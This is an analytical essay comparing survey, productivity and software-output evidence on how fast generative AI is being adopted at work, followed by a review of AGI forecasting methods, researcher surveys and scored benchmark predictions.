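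In the published survey, 10% of workers used generative AI every workday and another 17% used it on some days. Bick and colleagues had only broad answers from which to estimate hours of use. For example, someone who works 40 hours over five days might have used AI on several days but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour on each day they used it. That could mean anything from two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3% of the week, to four days of an hour, or 10%. Adding up such ranges for all workers, including those who never use AI, Bick and colleagues estimate in the published version that between 1% and 7% of all work hours are AI-assisted.

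Both ends of the new range are twice as high as those of the 0.5% to 3.5% range that Narayanan and Kapoor took from the first draft and that Narayanan showed at the World Bank. Their figure is out of date, though the new range still does not support the claim that AI had transformed work by 2024. In a podcast interview summarised by irvingwb (2025), Narayanan also put the intensity of use at about one hour a week, which is 2.5% of a 40-hour week and well within the new range.

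The 1984 survey had no question about hours, so we cannot know whether PCs were ahead by this measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion is a guess, though a plausible one for offices, where a secretary with a word processor may well have used it all day.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that average weekly hours of AI use among people who use it for work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers using it rose by nearly half. If hours per user were constant, the share of all work hours assisted by AI would have risen proportionally, to roughly 1.5% to 10%, and The FRED Blog does describe a steady rise in assisted hours. The flat average may hide heavier use by early adopters, though, because late adopters often use a product lightly and could have pulled the average down.

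The same paper also examines which tasks people use AI for. The researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they regularly did with AI. They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but the highest share for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Use ranged widely between occupations, with 81% of computer programmers using AI compared with 8% of receptionists. In many occupations, a good part of the staff used AI while colleagues doing nearly the same work did not. This is hard to explain by what the models can do, since everyone has access to roughly the same ones.

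There is some evidence that this will change with practice. People who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, and people whose jobs included one task suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Perhaps people need to learn to use it only once and can then apply it more widely. If so, use within each job should deepen over the next few years even if the models don't improve. According to Gallup, half of employees used AI at work in February 2026, but only 28% did so at least a few times a week and 13% daily, which leaves much room for more frequent use.

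The figures for firms differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and, as TechInformed reports from the same note, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. These figures can all be true. If 18 firms with 200 employees each use AI and 82 firms with 12 employees each do not, then 18% of firms have adopted AI and about 78% of employees work for one of them. Some of the gap also comes from who answers the survey, since an executive may not know what the staff do, and from how much use counts as adoption.

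### The chart of 100 million users

The best-known evidence for the speed of generative AI adoption is a chart of how long internet services took to reach 100 million users. ChatGPT took about two months, while Instagram, Facebook, Spotify and Netflix took years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the chart may be the most misleading piece of evidence in the debate.

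Narayanan and Kapoor partly criticize the choice of products with which ChatGPT's growth is compared. A social network is of little use until one's friends have joined, so it grows slowly at first, while a chatbot is useful to its first user. Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription and had a small catalogue at launch. Other products without these handicaps grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, including the game Pokémon Go and Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, which could recruit users from Instagram but turned out to be "something of a dud". Narayanan and Kapoor find it more impressive that Instagram reached a million users in two and a half months in 2010, when it ran only on the iPhone.

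They also object that the chart stops after ChatGPT's first two months. That is enough time for curious people to try something everyone is talking about, but far too short for them to change how they work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, growth then slowed, and ChatGPT took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. The first figure was an outside estimate of monthly users, while OpenAI's later totals count weekly users, so the comparison probably makes the slowdown look worse than it was.

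Growth then picked up again. OpenAI reported over 300 million weekly users in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that the total rose from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million later that year. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a total of 1.2 billion. The slow year was therefore no more typical than the first two months. This uneven growth supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, that the early figure was useless for predicting what came next, but it counts against any hint that interest had run out once curious people had tried ChatGPT.

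They used to dismiss the widespread feeling that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies as a bias towards the present, but they now think it has a real cause. In the 1990s people came to the internet slowly, as prices fell and connections improved, and often practised at work or at a friend's house before they paid for it at home. A new AI ability reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, so people must keep deciding whether to use new abilities, and most of the time they decide not to. Even among paying ChatGPT subscribers, fewer than 7% used the "thinking" models on a given day, according to a figure from Altman reported by O'Reilly.

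### Electric motors and adoption lags

The case for slow effects relies mainly on the example of electricity. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in Manhattan in 1882. CCIA's *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025) notes that connecting 10% of American households then took about three decades, and connecting a third took about four.

Factories were also slow to adopt electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, explains why. David wrote it to address why computers, by then common in offices, had done little for measured productivity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity accelerated sharply only in the 1920s.

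In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. When owners first switched to electricity, many replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand in line with a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, and a fault in one place did not stop the whole shop. But these changes worked best in a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still ran well had little reason to tear it down. At first, few architects and engineers knew how to design such factories.

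IESE Insight compares generative AI with electricity, which took 40 years to show up in the productivity statistics because firms first had to rethink their whole organisation. According to the article, the changes firms need to make to benefit from AI will also differ from one firm to another. An employee who uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report in half the time is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. The firm might gain more by checking whether anyone needs the report and dropping it if nobody does.

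The analogy with electricity is weaker on timing than on mechanism. Much of the delay in electrification came from factory buildings and machinery that lasted for decades, and an office can change its software and procedures sooner than a factory can replace its buildings. Electric power also had to become cheap, whereas ChatGPT was free from the start. Electricity is also only one example, and people cite it often partly because its adoption was slow.

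In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 and estimated each adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. The average lag was 45 years, but newer technologies had much shorter ones. Lags fell from more than a century for steam and motor ships to under two decades for the PC and less than ten years for the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* likewise argues that technologies spread faster over time and that AI has spread faster than most. Generative AI fits the trend well, since people in most of the world could use ChatGPT in the same week, five years after the transformer was invented.

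Although these lags are close in length to David's four decades, Comin and Hobijn measured how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, whereas David was explaining what happened after it had arrived. The first period can shrink to nothing without the second getting any shorter. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found, similarly, that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but had fallen further behind in how heavily they used them. The trend towards shorter lags may also look steeper than it is, because data that end in 2003 could not properly capture a technology from 1980 that needs sixty years to spread.

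### The boldest users

In the AI Futures Project's response to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander argues that they have been watching the wrong people. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of slow diffusion was software that makes decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend or which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They examined about 50 such uses and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One widely used sepsis tool had missed two-thirds of cases.

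Alexander accepts this but thinks it no longer matters. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire specialists and train its doctors, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He argues that doctors and lawyers brought the technology into their fields without going through their institutions, and that the most aggressive users will decide how fast it spreads. He also doubts that hours are the right measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

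The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The other side's figure of 76% is for "clinical decisions", a broad term, which may explain much of the gap. Both figures are too old to show how widely doctors use AI in 2026.

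The surveys support Alexander on informal use. Deming said in the Harvard interview that few companies had formally made AI part of their operations, but employees were using it anyway to write emails or look things up. But this is less new than Alexander suggests. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the founder of the online storage company Box, who saw "almost a one-to-one parallel" with the early 2010s, when frustrated employees signed up for Box on their own and brought it into their firms.

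If an employee uses AI and the manager does not know that a report now takes one hour instead of three, nobody changes the schedule, and the employee may simply have an easier afternoon. Bick and colleagues warn that the time people save may not appear in productivity statistics for this reason. The quick, informal adoption that Alexander describes therefore brings AI into the workplace without starting the reorganisation that, in David's history, produced most of the gain.

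The 2026 data also show that some workers can go around their institutions more easily than others. Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers used AI less than the nature of their tasks would predict, perhaps because of rules on confidential data, while people with a lot of freedom in their jobs used it more. Among chief executives, 80% used it. They have the power to reorganise their firms, and their own experience with AI might lead them to do so faster than the factory owners of 1900 did.

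Whether the boldest adopters determine the overall pace of change depends on how their work connects with everyone else's. If a tenth of workers double their output, the rest change nothing and everybody works separately, total output rises by 10%. If each product also needs work from the other nine-tenths, total output may hardly rise. If the bold adopters work for firms that can take customers from the others, the effect can eventually be much larger than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have the second situation in mind, and Alexander the third.

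His strongest example is the AI companies themselves, which have expert staff and face few regulations on how they use their own models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI assistance. This finding supports his argument better than any survey of the general public could.

### More code, fewer extra programs

The same gap between individual speed and finished work is easiest to study in software, because programmers leave dated public records of much of what they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. It covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a whole assignment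 alone.

The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because many apparent non-users use AI through a private account. The matching method is weaker than an experiment, because people may pick up a new tool just as a busy project begins. As a check, the economists applied the same method to coding tools without AI and compared their autocomplete results with earlier field experiments.

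The table shows output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main program after review, and a release is a numbered version for users.

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
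| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human work, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values they estimated, one can write a stage's output as

Y = (0.75 · U⁻³ + 0.25 · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

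where U is what arrives from the previous stage and H is the human work at this one, both equal to 1 before AI. If U doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 43%. If U becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and Y is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. So no amount of extra code can raise the next stage by more than 59% unless the people there also get more done.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%. Applying the formula five times to that figure gives 30% more commits and 9% more releases, compared with measured increases of 36% and 10%. The fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the economists chose its two constants to match the same data. They also call the model highly stylised. At the middle stages, the agents raised output by more than the model predicts, presumably because they also change files and open pull requests by themselves.

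The gain disappears once software reaches users. The number of new iPhone apps was between 30,000 and 50,000 a month until early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The economists could not tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or whether users have no more attention to give than before and cannot find the good ones.

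Quality may suffer inside firms too. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research programme on software teams, which found that teams that used more AI delivered more but had less stable systems. This was a correlation, and weaker teams may have relied more on AI.

This looks very much like the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it appears in the industry that has adopted AI most eagerly. It is less decisive against Alexander, because the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which does not need to find customers in an app store. That category includes nearly all the work that programmers at AI companies do to build the next model.

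Early estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy are small but not negligible. In late 2024, workers who used AI said it saved them 5.4% of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Including non-users, the saving was 1.4% of all work hours. Vistage reports an update from early 2025 that put the saving at 1.6% and the implied gain in labour productivity since ChatGPT's release at up to 1.3%. American productivity grew by 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, against 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, which amounts to about 1.9% of extra growth over those two and a half years. AI could account for a good part of it, which would mean it raised productivity far more quickly than electricity did. But the savings are workers' own guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken, and productivity growth often shifts by this much for other reasons.

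### When the technology does the adapting

In 1900, only people could redesign a factory around electric motors, and it took them decades. An AI system that can read a company's procedures, rewrite its software and teach its staff could do some of the reorganising itself. If it can, past lags are a poor guide to the next one, because every case in David's history and in Comin and Hobijn's data depended on people to do the adapting.

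The software data show signs of this. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, but agents also do part of the later work, and with them pull requests grew almost as much as commits. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the gap between gains in code and gains in finished software may shrink as the tools improve, though it had not by early 2026. The gain in commits rose from about 40% with autocomplete to 180% with the full set of tools, while the gain in releases rose only from 10% to 30%.

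Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI would remove the most important obstacles, since many of them lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its well-known drawbacks, because many organisations would have to agree to change it. In law and some sciences, faster work may only start an arms race, as when both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents. They concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

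Surveys will have trouble showing who is right, because hours of use are a poor measure of how much people rely on agents. Hours were a fair guide when people had to type every request to a chatbot, but someone who gives an agent two minutes of instructions and gets back a day's work will report two minutes. Hours per user stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026, which could mean that reliance on AI stopped deepening, or that it deepened in a way the survey question doesn't measure. People may also fail to report AI that works inside other programs, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

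AI companies' conversation records show what agents do, but seldom who asked for it or why. In one such data set, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are labeled "edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Most of the users in those conversations were presumably writing a legal brief or a research report, but the label doesn't show that. Such records also contain nothing about people who do not use AI. To see whether AI is doing the adapting, researchers would have to follow work through to the finished product, as Demirer's group did with code, but hospitals and law firms keep no public record of that kind.

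## Forecasting records and the effect of the chosen starting date

Anyone who forecasts AI from its past has to decide how far back to start. Starting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop gives seventy years of research that has not produced a machine able to do every intellectual job, while starting from the transformer gives nine years of very fast progress. A forecaster's view of history also affects which reference class they use and which trend they extend.

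### Counting failures from 1956 or from 2017

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much the starting date affects a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He deliberately ignored how AI systems work and how good they are. Instead, he imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that AGI has not arrived.

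The method extends a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose each year of research has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Before the research begins, the forecaster gives the first year a chance of 1 in N. Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so the estimate falls, and in Davidson's preferred version it stands at 1/(N + n) after n failures. The chance that the next year also fails is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying such fractions over k years, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

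chance of success within k years = k / (N − 1 + n + k)

Laplace's rule corresponds to N = 2. With 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, because N = 2 also implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research, and hardly any ambitious project deserves such confidence. He preferred an N between 100 and 1,000. His central estimate of 300 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

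The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived by 2026. The starting dates are those of Shannon's paper, the Dartmouth project, the transformer and ChatGPT.

| First-year chance | From 1948 | From 1956 | From 2017 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 11% | 12% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 9.3% | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
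| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2017 removes 61 failures. The forecast quadruples for someone who gave the first year an even chance, because those failures were nearly all their evidence that the problem is hard. It changes much less for someone who chose N = 300, because they already assumed the problem was hard.

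The 50% in the top row also depends on assuming N = 2, which has already produced a poor forecast. With a 2017 start, that assumption would have given a 90% chance of AGI by 2026. Within the range Davidson prefers, choosing 1956 or 2017 as the start changes the ten-year forecast by at most three percentage points, so in this model people can disagree about when generative AI began and still give nearly the same forecast.

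Davidson also tried much earlier starting dates. One could start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always wanted to automate their work. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2% whatever N is, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones. With N = 300, the chance then rose to about 3%.

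The forecast depends more on the unit counted than on the starting date. When Davidson replaced calendar years with 1% increases in the total work that AI researchers had done, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the compute of the largest training run raised it to 15%, partly because he gave a late starting date more weight in that version.

In his cautious case for compute, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, with compute a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, and would use roughly 2,200 times the compute of GPT-3. The largest runs have probably already passed 10²⁶ calculations, which is about three quarters of the way from GPT-3 to that level on a logarithmic scale. This has opposite effects in the model. The opportunities to develop AGI came much sooner than they would have if counted by calendar time, but most of those he had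 allowed for up to 2036 have now passed without AGI.

### Similar cases and extended trends

Davidson based the first-year chance on four reference classes. If AGI resembles the ambitious goals of established scientific fields, he thought 1 in 300 a conservative estimate and 1 in 50 an optimistic one. He lists 11 such goals that researchers reached, with a median time of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. If AGI belongs with the rare technologies that transform work and society, the chance should be below 1 in 130. Another class is notable open conjectures in mathematics, which mathematicians had been settling at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. This class has the best data, but Davidson considered it the least relevant.

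Changing 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 12%. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more. After combining several versions of the calculation, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The range is wide mainly because people disagree about which past cases AGI resembles, and the date AI research began contributes much less.

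The method does not account for how close existing systems are to the goal or how fast they are improving, which Davidson lists among its weaknesses. Forecasters who want to use that evidence usually extend a trend, so the starting date matters again. The AI Futures Project has done this with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI model can complete. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the project's original forecasting model used these time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would appear, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for code.

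METR's time horizon doubles more than twice as fast when measured from 2024 instead of 2019, so a forecaster who starts from 2024 expects models to reach any given task length in less than half the time. The starting date therefore changes the predicted speed of progress, whereas in Davidson's calculation it changes only the number of failures to explain.

### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

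ChatGPT's success came between two nearly identical surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts ran the first, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), from 12 June to 3 August 2022. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded (17%). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in October 2023 with four more conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses (15%).

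Both surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported answers from a 2019 survey. The surveys used different definitions and samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

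| Answers from | Year with an even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

AI Impacts first published 2059 as the date from the 2022 survey, but later corrections to the data moved it to 2060. The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first good image generators. It then moved by 13 years in about 14 months. The new date is back inside the range given a decade earlier by the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed, before most of the methods in ChatGPT existed.

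The answers also depend heavily on wording. The survey asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the year with a 50% chance was 2116 for occupations, 69 years later than for tasks. In the 2022 survey, it was 2164. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by fixed years put it 34 years away.

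Changing the phrasing made a difference of 17 years, more than the 13-year shift that made the news. Wording cannot explain that shift, however, because both surveys used the same phrasings in equal shares. The larger sample probably does not explain it either, since in the comparisons Grace's group made, the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

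Researchers may have changed their forecasts because they had learned something new or because they were influenced by the public mood. The survey also repeated 32 specific tasks from the 2022 version, most of which researchers expected AI to be able to do within ten years. If new evidence about AI's abilities had changed their minds, the dates for these tasks should have moved too. They moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The two long-range dates each moved about a third closer to 2022, whereas one year is an eighth of the wait for a task eight years away. Researchers therefore changed their general outlook far more than their expectations for particular tasks, which is consistent with an effect of public attention.

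There are two arguments against the view that researchers simply absorbed the public mood. First, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a real advance, and a researcher might reasonably have concluded from it that one general method would reach much further than expected. That would bring the forecast date for the remote goal closer without much changing the date for folding laundry. Second, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% in both years, although two famous open letters on the subject appeared in 2023. If the public mood had driven researchers' answers, this number would probably have risen.

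ChatGPT can't have been much of a technical surprise to people who could already use similar models. Most likely, GPT-4 supplied some evidence and the boom made researchers think harder about a question they had answered in passing. Nobody asked the respondents why they had changed their minds, so the surveys do not show how large each effect was.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

No one can yet check a forecast for 2047, but shorter-term forecasts do have a track record. The best-known part of it comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley. In August 2021 his group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

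| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU were both far out in the upper tails. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made the miss on MMLU look worse but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

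The forecasters had extended a trend that looked flat. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that better algorithms would be needed. Steinhardt admits he thought the Hypermind forecasts were aggressive. He suspects the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, although no such researcher had registered a prediction.

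This famous miss also depended on a single day. Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3%, appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, the forecast of 12.7% would have been an overestimate, and many people would have drawn the opposite lesson from it.

A year later the results were more mixed. Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH record had risen to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast, while the MMLU result was somewhat above the middle. Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well as him or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated MMLU performance. Steinhardt had pointed out beforehand that combining two published techniques could beat their median forecast.

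The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger competition from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI or pandemics and "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier contests. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

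The superforecasters did worse on AI. In their first round they were 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, but it was nearly 70% by mid-2023. Steinhardt thinks many of them had not heard of Minerva, which came out while they were making their forecasts. They raised their numbers in the final round. A result should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95% limit one time in twenty, but in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd still saw a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' new limit and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' limit.

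Forecasters have not always underestimated progress since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low. Most of these forecasts were still too low, but none missed by as much as the one for MATH.

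### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

In the month Steinhardt's contest opened, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. He described companies tuning large models into chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, then intense hype in 2023 about AI assistants, and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. These predictions, written 15 months before ChatGPT, were very close to what happened. He expected some advances too late, such as expert play at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He predicted this for 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a program that could compete with strong human players.

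His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda and automated censorship to divide the internet into a few ideological territories, each with its own technology. Politics in 2026 is bitter, but people with opposing views still largely use the same search engines and chatbots. One likely reason is that he could extrapolate technical trends, including OpenAI's 2020 measurements of how error falls with compute, but no comparable data existed for how voters, companies and governments would react.

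The scenario is also famous because much of it came true. Many people made written predictions about AI in 2021, and few readers have gone back to look for the ones that were wrong.

### What experts, staff and the public expect in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

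These dates are close to the researchers' 2047 from three years earlier, but the question is different. It leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier, and requires a majority of the panel to agree, which could make it later. The experts were also very unsure, giving a one-in-four chance of 2039 or sooner and the same chance of later than 2065.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts were for slower progress than the existing trend implied. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability on METR's test. The median expert expected this to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the measure doubled at the rates METR found for 50% reliability, it would reach eight hours in seven to 16 months. The experts therefore either expected a sharp slowdown or did not do this calculation.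 For the end of 2026, the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel also, in effect, chose a reference class for AI by rating its likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Many of the forecasters whom Narayanan and Kapoor might hope to persuade already accept electricity as the best single comparison, although the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of about one in three.

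In August, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of 1,334 employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of 10,980 US adults. Staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers thought it would be able to do 28% of theirs. The share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44% in a further survey in September, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

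The two groups disagreed much less about the present. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought an existing system could plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to manage a study by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. In 2023, Grace's respondents had put a comparable task, researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 19 years away. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, while at most 2% of staff thought so.

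Access to better models could explain the gap. TecnoAndroid infers that it can't, because it would then affect judgements of the present too. But employees have watched one unreleased model follow another, so they have better evidence about the speed of progress even if they agree with everyone else about what AI can do now. They also report larger benefits from the tools: 59% said that AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the Americans who use AI at work. On the other hand, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and Anthropic's value depends on that expectation, so the survey cannot show how far employees' forecasts reflect knowledge rather than hope.

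### What past misses justify

Results fell outside forecasters' 95% limits on more than one benchmark, so those forecasters were too sure of themselves, and anyone using similar methods should set wider ranges, especially upwards. There is also reason to distrust a flat trend on a new test, since scores on MATH rose from 7% to 50% with a single model.

Moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount is much harder to justify, because there are few independent misses from which to calculate the correction. MATH and MMLU both improved because language models got better, so they are closer to one surprise than to two, while progress on the altered images was slower than expected. A forecaster who knows that past forecasts were too slow can also allow for this, so adding a further correction may count the same evidence twice.

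Individuals who publicly revise their AGI forecasts have not moved them steadily in one direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have given several dates for AGI. Their dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Tracking the same people avoids a problem with surveys, where an average can change because different people answered. According to the post, consistent forecasters should also not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. For example, if Kokotajlo had known in 2024 that he would move his date later the following year, he should have moved it later at once.

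Being wrong about a benchmark is weak evidence that a forecaster will be wrong about other kinds of question. Forecasters whose predicted dates for competition mathematics were three years too late may be right, or even too early, about when hospitals will reorganise around AI. Kokotajlo's scenario suggests that skill at one kind of forecast does not carry over to the other.

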